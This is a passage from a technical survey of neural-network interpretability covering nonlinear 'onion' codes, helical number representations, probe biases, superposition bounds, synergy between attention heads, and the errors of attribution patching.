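where $e(i)$ is the vector for symbol $i$ and the scales $s_1, s_2, \dots$ shrink quickly. The first symbol dominates, so the network outputs it. That output becomes the next input, and the network subtracts the symbol from its memory, which leaves the second symbol on top. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. To change the symbol at position $j$, they added the difference between the new and old symbol vectors, multiplied by a learned scale for that position.

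| Size of memory vector | Separate directions for each symbol | Separate directions for each pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

*Success rate of each kind of intervention.*

Decimal numbers work in a similar way. A single value such as 0.372 encodes three digits, each at a different scale. As the number rises from 0.000 to 0.999, the first digit never decreases, but the last digit is extremely nonmonotonic, running from 0 to 9 a hundred times. If all the digits are random, the number's correlation with its first digit is above 0.99 and its correlation with its last digit is only about 0.01, even though the number determines both digits exactly.

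In the onion code, a symbol has the same direction at every position, so any direction a probe uses will mix information from all positions. The code suits a small memory because separate directions for 30 symbols at each position would require nearly 300 directions in a 64-dimensional space, while the onion code needs only 30.

An ordinary nonlinear probe failed on the 64-unit networks too. Only decoders that removed one symbol at a time could read the sequence, and a probe designed for the onion code reached 98% accuracy. Csordás and colleagues say that other decoders can't read such a code. That is probably too strong, because a large enough nonlinear network could in principle learn the whole lookup table. But the result undermines the common check of trying both a linear and a nonlinear probe, since a feature may still be there when both fail.

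It is unclear how widely this finding applies. The two largest networks had linear codes, and the onion intervention probably worked on them only because their gates also close in order. The onion code suits memories that a network reads out in sequence, and Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers. They suggest that large language models may face similar pressure because they hold many features in comparatively few dimensions.

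### Curved codes for numbers and counts

The circle and onion results date from 2024, and the language models in those experiments are now old. Lee and colleagues list two later studies, both from 2025, that found spirals. One found a spiral for the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and the other found one for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

The most detailed case is a counting task that Claude 3.5 Haiku performs when it continues text with a fixed line width. The model receives chunks of text rather than characters, but it must compute how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that the model represents the character count along a curve in a few dimensions. Families of features divide up this curve much like place cells, the brain cells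 that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Each feature is active over a limited range of counts, so its activation rises and then falls as the line grows.

Attention heads then twist the curve that represents the count to estimate the distance to the edge of the line. The model arranges its estimates at right angles to each other, so a linear boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it should continue, even though the count itself is encoded on a curve.

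*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares such a count code with an ideal helix, a curve like a coiled spring, with coordinates

$$\big(\cos(2\pi v/T),\ \sin(2\pi v/T),\ v/T\big)$$

for a count $v$ and a period $T$. The third coordinate simply grows with the count, so a linear regression can read the count from a helix while ignoring the coil. The fit was only partial. Over counts from 20 to 300, the helix captured 18% of the variance in the activations of the original model, and 19% and 34% in two fine-tuned versions. Deleting the helix had little effect on line breaking within the main range of widths, though errors increased as lines got wider. The model may have another source for the count on shorter lines, or the helix may be an incomplete description of its code.

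### Numbers along a line

Other studies found that linear methods were enough to predict numbers from activations. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B about six numeric properties, such as people's birth years and the populations of towns, using 1,000 well-known people or places for each property. They predicted the model's answers from its activations with partial least squares, a form of linear regression that first finds the few directions most closely tied to the answer. The $R^2$ was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43.

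Moving the activations along these directions also changed the answers. The model normally gives 1902 as Karl Popper's birth year. Increasingly large pushes along one direction raised the answer to as late as 2012, and pushes the opposite way lowered it to as early as 1880. Along another direction, the answer fell to 1619 and then rose to 1888 with a stronger push.

Heinzerling and Inui use "direction" loosely, for any small linear subspace. A property typically needed two to six dimensions to reach 95% of the best $R^2$. A helical encoding would also pass this test, so these results show that the number is linearly readable, but not that it is encoded along a straight line.

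Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) compared linear and nonlinear probes in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained probes to predict the logarithm of each number. The linear probes had a very high $R^2$, and nonlinear probes with 256 hidden units showed no clear advantage.

The high $R^2$ is weak evidence that the probes are precise, because the numbers cover nine orders of magnitude. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, a probe that recovered only the number of digits would already score about 0.99. On a stricter test, fewer than half of the linear probes' predictions at every layer were within 1% of the true value. Zhu and colleagues consider two explanations: the model may encode the numbers more precisely in a nonlinear form, or its encoding may itself be imprecise. Nonlinear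 probes did no better than linear ones. This favours the second explanation only weakly, because the nonlinear probes had roughly 7,000 training examples and the onion code shows that such probes can fail.

Their interventions also gave mixed results. Pushing Mistral's activations along the probe's direction in layers 14 to 19 increased the answer in 73% of cases. But when they patched single digits of 5678 in 5678 + 1234 with activations from 9999, the model answered as if only the patched digit had changed. Patching the third digit gave 6932, the answer to 5698 + 1234. Linear probes at the later digits can read the value of the number so far, but the model seems to use only the digit itself from each of those positions.

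### What linear tools can show

Researchers may be finding linear features because they look for them with linear tools. The 2023 essay gives this as the way its thesis could fail, since people may notice only the linear part of a network.

The argument can be made precise. Suppose a share $q$ of a network's features is linear, and a method finds linear features at a rate $d_L$ and nonlinear ones at a rate $d_N$. The share of linear features among those it finds is then

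$$\frac{q\,d_L}{q\,d_L + (1-q)\,d_N}.$$

With $d_L = 0.9$ and $d_N = 0.05$, the catalogue is 95% linear if half of the network's features are linear, and 99% linear if 90% of them are. If $d_N$ is zero, both catalogues are entirely linear. A long list of linear features is therefore weak evidence about $q$ unless someone has measured how well the method detects nonlinear ones.

This is a good objection to the strong hypothesis, but not to the weak one. Each successful probe, checked on fresh data and against an untrained network, still shows that one feature is linearly readable. Some of the evidence also comes from predictions that could have failed, such as Olah's about OthelloGPT.

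Counting papers is a poor way to estimate how often networks encode features nonlinearly. Lee and colleagues list 11 papers that report examples supporting the hypothesis that networks encode features linearly, six that report counterexamples, and nearly 40 that assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. Researchers didn't choose the features at random, and those who assumed the hypothesis couldn't have found a counterexample without trying nonlinear alternatives.

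### Smith's case against the strong hypothesis

In his essay, Smith accepts that linear features are common but argues against the idea that they could completely describe a network. He mainly criticizes research with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a very long list of directions and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Some researchers hoped that a long enough list would cover everything a model represents.

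One of Smith's objections is that features have no natural unit. A model might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large SAE could learn nine directions instead, one for each combination, and it isn't obvious whether the model has six features or nine. The share of features that is linear therefore also depends on how one counts them.

Smith also argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can know something without storing it anywhere. If a chess player follows a rule by consulting an inner copy of it, something still has to apply that copy. The system can't keep consulting further copies forever, so at some point it must behave in accordance with the rule without consulting one. Smith's example is the chess program AlphaZero, which may choose a move because a long search through later positions favoured it. The program stores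 the choice, but the reason may not exist anywhere as a separate item. Smith uses the example only to show that such knowledge is possible, and would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model. If a network knows things in this way, a better probe won't help, because no activation has to encode that knowledge.

Commenters on the essay raised two main objections. The first was that nobody can currently tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true with features humans can't interpret. Smith answered that a mechanism with a clear function that doesn't break down into independent directions would count against the hypothesis, and he cited the circles as an example. The second was that if a network has to make a decision based on a feature, there must be a direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. Smith replied that the question is ultimately empirical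 and that the many robust examples of linear features are better evidence than this theoretical argument. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he should have been bolder and called the hypothesis wrong. He also thinks the field has largely moved away from it and now uses SAEs more for exploration.

### Searches without the bias

A fairer search would start with information a network demonstrably has, choose it before anyone looks at the activations, and test for nonlinear encodings as thoroughly as linear ones. Little work of this kind exists for language models.

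In a 2025 study described by Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues tested whether a linear map could turn a model's activations for a subject, such as a country, into those for a related object, such as its capital. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this worked for pairs that often occur together in the training text. It failed for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives, although earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of relation well. The study meets part of the standard because it shows that linear maps can miss relations a model has learned, but it doesn't identify how the model encodes them.

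Engels and colleagues searched without choosing features in advance. They took the directions that SAEs had learned from GPT-2, grouped those that pointed in similar directions, and examined 1,000 groups for shapes that don't split into separate one-dimensional features. One score measured whether a shape's two coordinates remained dependent on each other under every rotation. The other measured whether the shape was a mixture of features that are never active together. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores, so the search can detect features of this kind. But the researchers could interpret few of the other high-scoring groups. They don't know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, were missed by the grouping or are just hard to interpret.

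Even this search has a linear bias, because an SAE rebuilds activations as sums of directions. An onion code would probably not show up as its own group, since each symbol has the same direction at every position. Csordás and colleagues found the onion code because the task guaranteed that the information was in the vector, so they had reason to keep looking after two linear hypotheses failed.

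## Features spread over many units

A linear probe can still detect a feature spread over many units, as the earlier example of 1,000 faint neurons showed, but it needs more data. Suppose a layer has 400 such neurons, each shifted by 0.1 standard deviations when the feature is present, with independent noise. A probe that reads only one of them is right 52% of the time. In the best weighted sum, the gap between examples with and without the feature grows with the square root of the number of neurons, so using all 400 widens it to $0.1\sqrt{400} = 2$ standard deviations and raises accuracy to 84%.

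The 84% assumes that the researcher already knows the right weights. A simple way to estimate them is to subtract the average activation vector without the feature from the average with it. If there are $n$ labelled examples of each kind and $d$ neurons, and $\Delta$ is the best possible gap, the accuracy on fresh examples is about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2d/(n\Delta^2)}}\right),$$

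where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $t$. With $d = 400$ and $\Delta = 2$, that gives 72% for 100 examples of each kind and 82% for 1,000. Accuracy on the training examples is no guide here. A hyperplane can almost always split 200 points in 400 dimensions in any way one likes, so a logistic probe could fit them perfectly even if someone had shuffled the labels.

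Testing the neurons one at a time wastes most of the same data. If the researcher allows a 5% chance of any false alarm across the 400 tests, 100 examples of each kind reveal on average less than one neuron, and 1,000 examples reveal about 22. The best weighted sum of 22 such neurons is right only 59% of the time. (Geneticists face the same arithmetic with traits that depend on thousands of variants.)

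Assuming that noise is independent across neurons can overstate the best possible accuracy. If all 400 neurons shift in the same direction and the noise in each pair has a correlation of just 0.01, the best possible accuracy drops from 84% to 67%, and adding more neurons of the same kind cannot raise it above 69%. If half of the neurons shift up and half shift down, the shared noise cancels and accuracy does not drop.

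### Why hard features take up less of the variance

Some features that a network computes also take up more of its activity than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network to output two unrelated features of vectors of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is XOR extended to four bits, so no three of those inputs give any information about it. The network learned to output both features perfectly on inputs that weren't in its training data.

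In the follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in the activations of the layer just before the output, and the hard one only about 5%. They measured this by predicting the activations from each feature, as in the reverse $R^2$ of Kutluozen and colleagues. A linear probe trained on the right labels would find both features in this layer, because the network's own output is a linear readout of it. But methods that treat variance as a sign of importance can underrate the hard feature.

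The easy feature explains more variance than the hard one partly because the network learns it first. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, but the variance that feature explains keeps growing long afterwards, fastest while the network is getting better at the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues taught a network the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

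The rest arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. It can build the XOR of two inputs as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods need different intermediate results, and each discards information that the other keeps, so no transformation can turn one set of activations exactly into the other. By contrast, all the simple ways of encoding a linear feature are linearly equivalent. Part of the activity devoted to a nonlinear feature therefore represents intermediate results that don't line up with the final answer.

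To test this, the researchers gave every possible pattern of the relevant inputs its own label (16 patterns for a four-input feature) and measured the variance that all the patterns explained together. This captures any function of those inputs, however the network encodes it. This correction alone still left a large gap in explained variance between the easy and hard features. When the researchers also taught the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

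The direction of the bias varies. Features present in 10% of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In ResNets, image networks whose connections skip over layers, an object's shape explained more variance than its colour, even though colour was easier to learn. Combining the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, slightly favoured the hard feature in the small networks once training had converged. Most of these experiments used small models and artificial data, so the size of the effect in a current language model is unknown.

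### Which methods inherit the bias

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few. In one network that Lampinen and colleagues trained, the top two components identified the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Adding more easy features pushed the hard one into later components. The solver who found the "country" code in BlueDot's puzzle kept eight components before looking for it. This worked because those components contained "country", but the same shortcut can remove a low-variance feature before anyone probes for it.

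Representational similarity analysis compares two networks, or a network and a brain, by checking whether the same pairs of inputs are close together in both. By this measure, a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, but very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks.

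Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) probably have the same weakness, though Lampinen and colleagues argue this from how SAEs learn and didn't test it. SAE training penalises squared reconstruction error. Leaving out a feature that accounts for 5% of the variance can add only about 5% of the total variance to that error, so training may favour omitting the feature if that keeps the code sparser.

Supervised probes mostly avoid this problem because their labels specify the target feature, but the labels have to separate the easy feature from the hard one. The researchers trained classifiers on the activations to predict a new label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one, and nonlinear classifiers behaved much like linear ones. A probe for a hard feature could likewise track an easy feature that occurs with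 it in the training examples.

A low-variance feature can matter just as much to the output. Adding a multiple of the hard feature's direction to the activations flipped the network's answers about that feature without affecting its other answers, and this took a smaller change than the easy feature required. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers study the features that produce strong signals and overlook others that the behaviour depends on just as much.

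### Linearly represented but not linearly accessible

In the network above, two features shared a layer with dimensions to spare. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so the features interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) works through the smallest case, in which two independent features, each present with probability $p$, share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The best linear prediction of $f_1$ from $h$ has an $R^2$ of 1/2, however rare the features are. A ReLU applied to $h$ is wrong only when both features are present, so its $R^2$ is $1 - p/(1-p)$, or 0.99 when $p$ is 1%.

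How serious this miss is depends on how the probe is scored. The cap of 1/2 applies to regression but not to classification. A probe that only classifies whether $f_1$ is present can use a cut-off between 0 and 1, and then it too is wrong only when both features are present.

The general problem needs a distinction that writers on the linear representation hypothesis often blur. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call features linearly represented if the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, $h = \sum_j z_j a_j$, where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $a_j$ its direction. Features are linearly accessible if some probe vector $b_i$ recovers each strength to within a fixed error $\epsilon$. Applying the probe gives

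$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j),$$

and the sum on the right is interference from the other features.

Suppose there are $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active in any input. If the decoder can be nonlinear, a number of dimensions on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ is enough, a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For linear decoders, Garg and colleagues prove that the number must be at least on the order of

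$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k},$$

and that $k^2 \log m$ is enough, in each case up to a factor that depends on $\epsilon$.

The square arises because interference adds up. With $k$ features active, each overlap $b_i \cdot a_j$ must stay below about $\epsilon/k$ to keep the total under $\epsilon$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ has to grow with $k^2$. Choosing the directions more carefully doesn't help much, because if $d$ is too small, some probe must overlap by more than $\epsilon/k$ with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, and an input in which exactly those features are active at full strength makes the reading wrong by more than $\epsilon$. A similar bound holds for yes-or-no features, even with an offset and a ReLU after the probe.

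Features can remain linearly accessible under a great deal of superposition, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions as long as few are active at once. Linear recovery becomes harder when an input has many active features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million concepts with 100 active at a time, where nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions.

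Those numbers are less solid than they look. They come from setting the unknown constants in both formulas to 1. The linear bound for graded features also applies only when $\epsilon$ is larger than $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5/m}$, which is 2.2 in this example, although no feature's strength exceeds 1. (Garg and colleagues state the yes-or-no version under a looser condition, which the example does meet.)

A more important limitation is that the bounds describe the worst case. The probe must be right for every possible set of $k$ active features, including the set that interferes most. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) instead analyses random directions with one fixed set of active features. By a rough calculation, if 100 features of strength 1 are active in 4,096 dimensions, random interference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/4096}$, or about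 0.16. A probe that detects a feature whenever its output is above 0.7 would then miss about 3% of the inputs that have it and wrongly flag about four in a million of the rest. It would achieve these error rates with a fifth of the dimensions that the worst-case example requires.

Real text presumably lies between these cases. If a model gives related concepts overlapping directions, and those concepts tend to appear in the same passages, interference will be worse than it would be by chance.

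### New combinations of features

Superposition also affects how well a probe generalises. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained probes on some combinations of active features and tested them on others. A small version of their set-up, with three features in a plane, shows the problem.

Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart, each strength lies between 0 and 1, and at most two features are active at once. The probe is trained to classify whether the strength of feature 1 is above 0.5, using examples that contain features 1 and 2 together or features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. It can classify all of them correctly by projecting the activations onto a direction on which feature 2 has no effect. But the three feature directions add up to zero, so any projection that ignores feature 2 and counts feature 1 positively must count feature 3 negatively by the same amount. When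 features 1 and 3 appear together, the probe's output is $z_1 - z_3$ instead of $z_1$. If the strengths are spread evenly, its accuracy on these examples falls from 100% to 62.5%, and it detects only a quarter of the cases in which feature 1 is above 0.5.

In three dimensions the probe would have read $z_1$. In the plane, a decoder can still get every case right if it uses the fact that at most two features are active. Each point lies between only one pair of directions, so the decoder can identify the pair and then solve for the two strengths. Sparse coding works on this principle. For every input, it solves a small optimisation problem to find a few directions that add up to the activation vector.

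In the larger simulations, with 50 to 10,000 features, sparse coding that was given the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations at every size. When it had to learn the directions from data, it scored 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more features, it learned the directions badly and did worse than the probe. SAEs gave no consistent advantage over probing the raw activations.

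The explanation for the SAEs' failure has changed. An SAE learns a list of directions and an encoder, which estimates in a single step how strongly each direction is active. In the abstract published with the conference paper, Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the encoder and report that sparse coding does substantially better even with the SAE's own directions. In a later version, they say that replacing the encoder doesn't close the gap because the directions are substantially wrong. That makes the problem harder to fix, since an encoder is easy to swap but nobody in these experiments learned good directions for thousands of features.

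The evidence for failure on new combinations comes entirely from synthetic data. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from 2024, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and SAEs 94.6%. Training and test texts were of the same kinds, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from training. So superposition barely lowered the linear probes' scores on ordinary test data, and how much it harms them on unusual combinations in real models is unknown.

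### Information that no single site holds

The features so far were all present in the layer that the researcher examined, but a network could also split a feature between two sites so that neither alone contains any information about it. Let $x$ be the bit of interest and $r$ a fair random bit independent of $x$. One site stores $r$ and the other stores the XOR of $x$ and $r$. Each site is 0 half of the time and 1 half of the time regardless of $x$, so even the most flexible nonlinear probe would score 50% at either one. A probe that reads both sites can recover $x$ exactly if it can compute XOR.

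In a transformer, the two sites might both add their bits to the residual stream along the same direction. Their total is then 1 when $x$ is 1, and either 0 or 2 when $x$ is 0. The split bit $x$ is now encoded as a band in the middle of the total's range, which a linear probe misses for the reasons given earlier.

The same trick works with any number of sites, but the computation needed to find it grows quickly with that number. A thousand components make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Researchers who look for such effects in real models therefore rely on summaries of pairs, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains.

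In information theory, synergy is information available only from several sources together, and redundancy is information that each source provides by itself. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, estimated both for pairs of attention heads in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and for pairs of expert modules in a DeepSeek model. They recorded the size of each head's output at every step while the model wrote 100-token responses, then ranked the heads by how synergistic, rather than redundant, their interactions were. The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers. In Pythia-1B, a model with published training checkpoints, this pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark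 more than adding it to random heads did, and adding it to redundant heads lowered them least.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports the opposite for triples of heads, all of which were redundant. But its results for GPT-2 and BERT come from the first layer, where Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found mostly redundancy.

These results suggest that trained models combine information across components, but they are only weak evidence that the models hide features in the way the XOR example does. The size of a head's output is a single number that leaves out nearly everything the head writes, and none of these studies identified a feature that was absent from each head but present in the pair. The ranking is also relative, so it doesn't measure how much synergy there is. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so the damage from disturbing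 them may partly reflect the importance of those layers.

### Encrypted representations

Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case of information that is present but unreadable. It is a family of cryptographic schemes that let a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces another encrypted value, which anyone with the key can decrypt to get the result of the same step on the original data. Lampinen and colleagues use it to show that a system can compute systematically with features that have no readable format at any stage. No practical probe could read any of the intermediate values without the key, because the encryption is designed to prevent this.

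The encryption example is a conceptual case, presented without citing any network that learned such a scheme through ordinary training. The strangest codes found so far, such as the onion code in small recurrent networks, became readable once someone built the right decoder. There are also reasons to doubt that training would produce encryption unprompted. Computing on encrypted data is generally too slow for many practical uses, and later layers have to use what earlier layers produce, which favours formats that are easy to read. A language model that reads and writes ordinary text would also need to decrypt the data itself, so the key would be somewhere in its weights. The example does refute the claim that a network *must* store whatever it uses in a form that probes can read.

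### Removing selective units

Linear probes can rate units as important even when removing them does little harm to the network. *Much Easier Said Than Done* compared linear probes with ablation in four image-recognition networks, AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. The probes picked out highly selective units, which respond much more to one class of input than to others, as the most important. Ablating those units caused only small losses in performance, and in some cases none. The units that probes identified were only weakly related to those that ablation identified. A combination of a unit's selectivity and its average activity was a better predictor of the damage from removing a group of units.

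One reason for this is that a very selective unit may be inactive on most inputs, so removing it changes nothing for them. Another is that a unit can carry real information about a feature even though the network could lose that unit without visible harm. Among the 400 neurons described at the start of this section, removing any one lowers the best possible accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points, and removing half still leaves it at 76%.

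The result also depends on how damage is measured. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a unit selective for beds hardly changed an image network's overall accuracy but made it much worse at recognizing bed-related classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, a loss of 50 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.05 points.

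Other early studies had conflicting results. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes one in which removing single units suggested that selectivity was unimportant, while removing many together suggested that it was mildly useful. In another study, of language networks, units selective for linguistic features mattered more than other units. Ablation can't show whether a network needed selective units to learn, so Leavitt and Morcos changed the training to encourage or discourage selectivity. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), they found that selectivity was neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

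These older results come mostly from image networks, but a recent language-model experiment is consistent with them. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a model with logic-like units, some of which distinguish function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating one such unit changed the model's next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount, because training had spread the feature over many units. The paper recommends instead removing the feature's direction from the whole layer, which removes it from every unit at once. This only works if the feature's direction is already known.

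## What attribution misses

Researchers use attribution patching because exact patching is too slow for large models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Attribution patching can give a low score to a component that matters, either because the gradient poorly estimates the effect of patching or because patching itself has no effect.

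### A first-order estimate of patching

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the clean input, $a + \delta$ the value that replaces it, and $M$ the number computed from the output. The exact effect of patching has the Taylor expansion

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

where $\nabla M$ is the gradient, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\Phi$ collects everything of higher order. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest. (The formula given earlier measured the drop from the clean run, so its sign is the opposite.)

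Suppose the output depends on a single activation as $f(a) = (a-1)^2$, and the clean activation is 0.

| Patch | Exact change | Gradient at the start | Gradient at the end | Two terms, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 | −4 | +4 | 0 |

For the patch from 0 to 1, the gradient at 0 gives twice the true effect, and the gradient at 1 gives zero because the curve is flat there. Adding the second-order term at 0 gives the exact effect, −1, because $f$ is quadratic.

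The patch from 0 to 2 is worse, because the exact method fails too. The output falls from 1 to 0 and climbs back to 1, so the patch changes nothing and the component looks irrelevant. Integrated gradients gives the same answer, because by the fundamental theorem of calculus

$$\delta\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla M(a+t\delta)\,dt = M(a+\delta) - M(a),$$

which is zero here. Oddly, the crude gradient at 0 does register the dependence, although −4 is wrong as an estimate of the patch. Using several replacement values would expose the problem, since only a value of 2 leaves the output exactly where it was. Integrating the absolute slope would too, and gives 2.

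Averaging over prompts can hide a component in a similar way. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect. If patching moves the activation from 0 to 1 on half of the prompts and from 1 to 0 on the other half, the effects of −1 and +1 average to zero. Their gradient-based score takes the absolute value on each prompt before averaging, so opposite effects don't cancel.

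### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching in open language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They were mainly interested in false negatives, which are important components that receive low scores. Researchers can rule out false positives by patching the highest-scoring components afterwards, but finding a false negative means patching all the others. They found two common causes of false negatives.

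Attribution can miss the effect of patching when attention is saturated. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from that token and the ones before it, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. When only one key changes, its weight follows the S-shaped curve $\sigma(t)$ that also appears in a logistic probe. Suppose the key's score relative to the other keys is 6, and patching lowers it to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so attribution, which uses the slope there, predicts a drop of 0.02, more than 40 times too small.

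The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from that point on. For a query, the estimate becomes

$$\big(\text{attn}_{\text{patched}} - \text{attn}_{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial\,\text{attn}}.$$

Doing the same for every key means accounting for its effect on the weights of many later tokens. Because changing one key leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other, handling all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra runs of the model.

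The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. If $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, the score for one prompt is

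$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{I}_\ell\big|.$$

Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.1. The score rises from 0.1 to about 0.53. This moves the component up the ranking, so a researcher is more likely to check it, although the score still doesn't match the true effect.

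Kramár and colleagues report the gains mostly as curves showing how many model runs it takes to find and confirm the largest effects. On a prompt pair about cities and their countries, correcting the queries and keys brought most of the improvement for attention components in the 12-billion-parameter model. GradDrop helped more with neurons. The three neurons whose ranks it improved most clearly had direct-to-total effect ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have any direct effect. Cancellation should produce high ratios like the first two. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must be between indirect routes.

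GradDrop is less useful across many prompts, because cancellation depends heavily on the prompt and averaging already reduces its effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP\* for single prompt pairs. For many prompts, they recommend attribution patching with only the attention correction for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons. They also provide a statistical bound on the effects AtP\* may have missed.

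In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested their own version of AtP\* on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Their version lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, and from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons patched before their activation function. These figures are only a rough guide, because Zhang and Wang describe GradDrop as suppressing the gradient from components whose activation region changes, which isn't how Kramár and colleagues define it.

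### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang estimate the error from the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$. They can compute this term without building the full matrix $H$, which would be enormous, because differentiating the scalar $\nabla M\cdot\delta$ gives the product $H\delta$ directly. In their timings, the estimate took a little under three times as long as attribution patching. The remaining error is at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $L_3$ bounds how fast the second derivatives change along the path.

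They argue that most of the error comes from the network's response downstream of the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. In three model families, the second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local curvature alone gave errors above 750%.

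For neurons this argument is weaker than it looks. If a neuron receives $z$ and outputs $h = g(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = g''(z)\,\frac{dM}{dh} + g'(z)^2\,\frac{d^2M}{dh^2}.$$

Zhang and Wang tested a local correction, $\frac{1}{2}g''(z)\delta^2$, that leaves out the factor $dM/dh$, so its failure doesn't show that the activation function is unimportant. Their other results suggest that it matters a lot. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4% when they patched them after it. The argument holds better for attention heads, which they patched at the output, where any curvature must come from later in the network.

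To decide which estimates to trust, they define a reliability score

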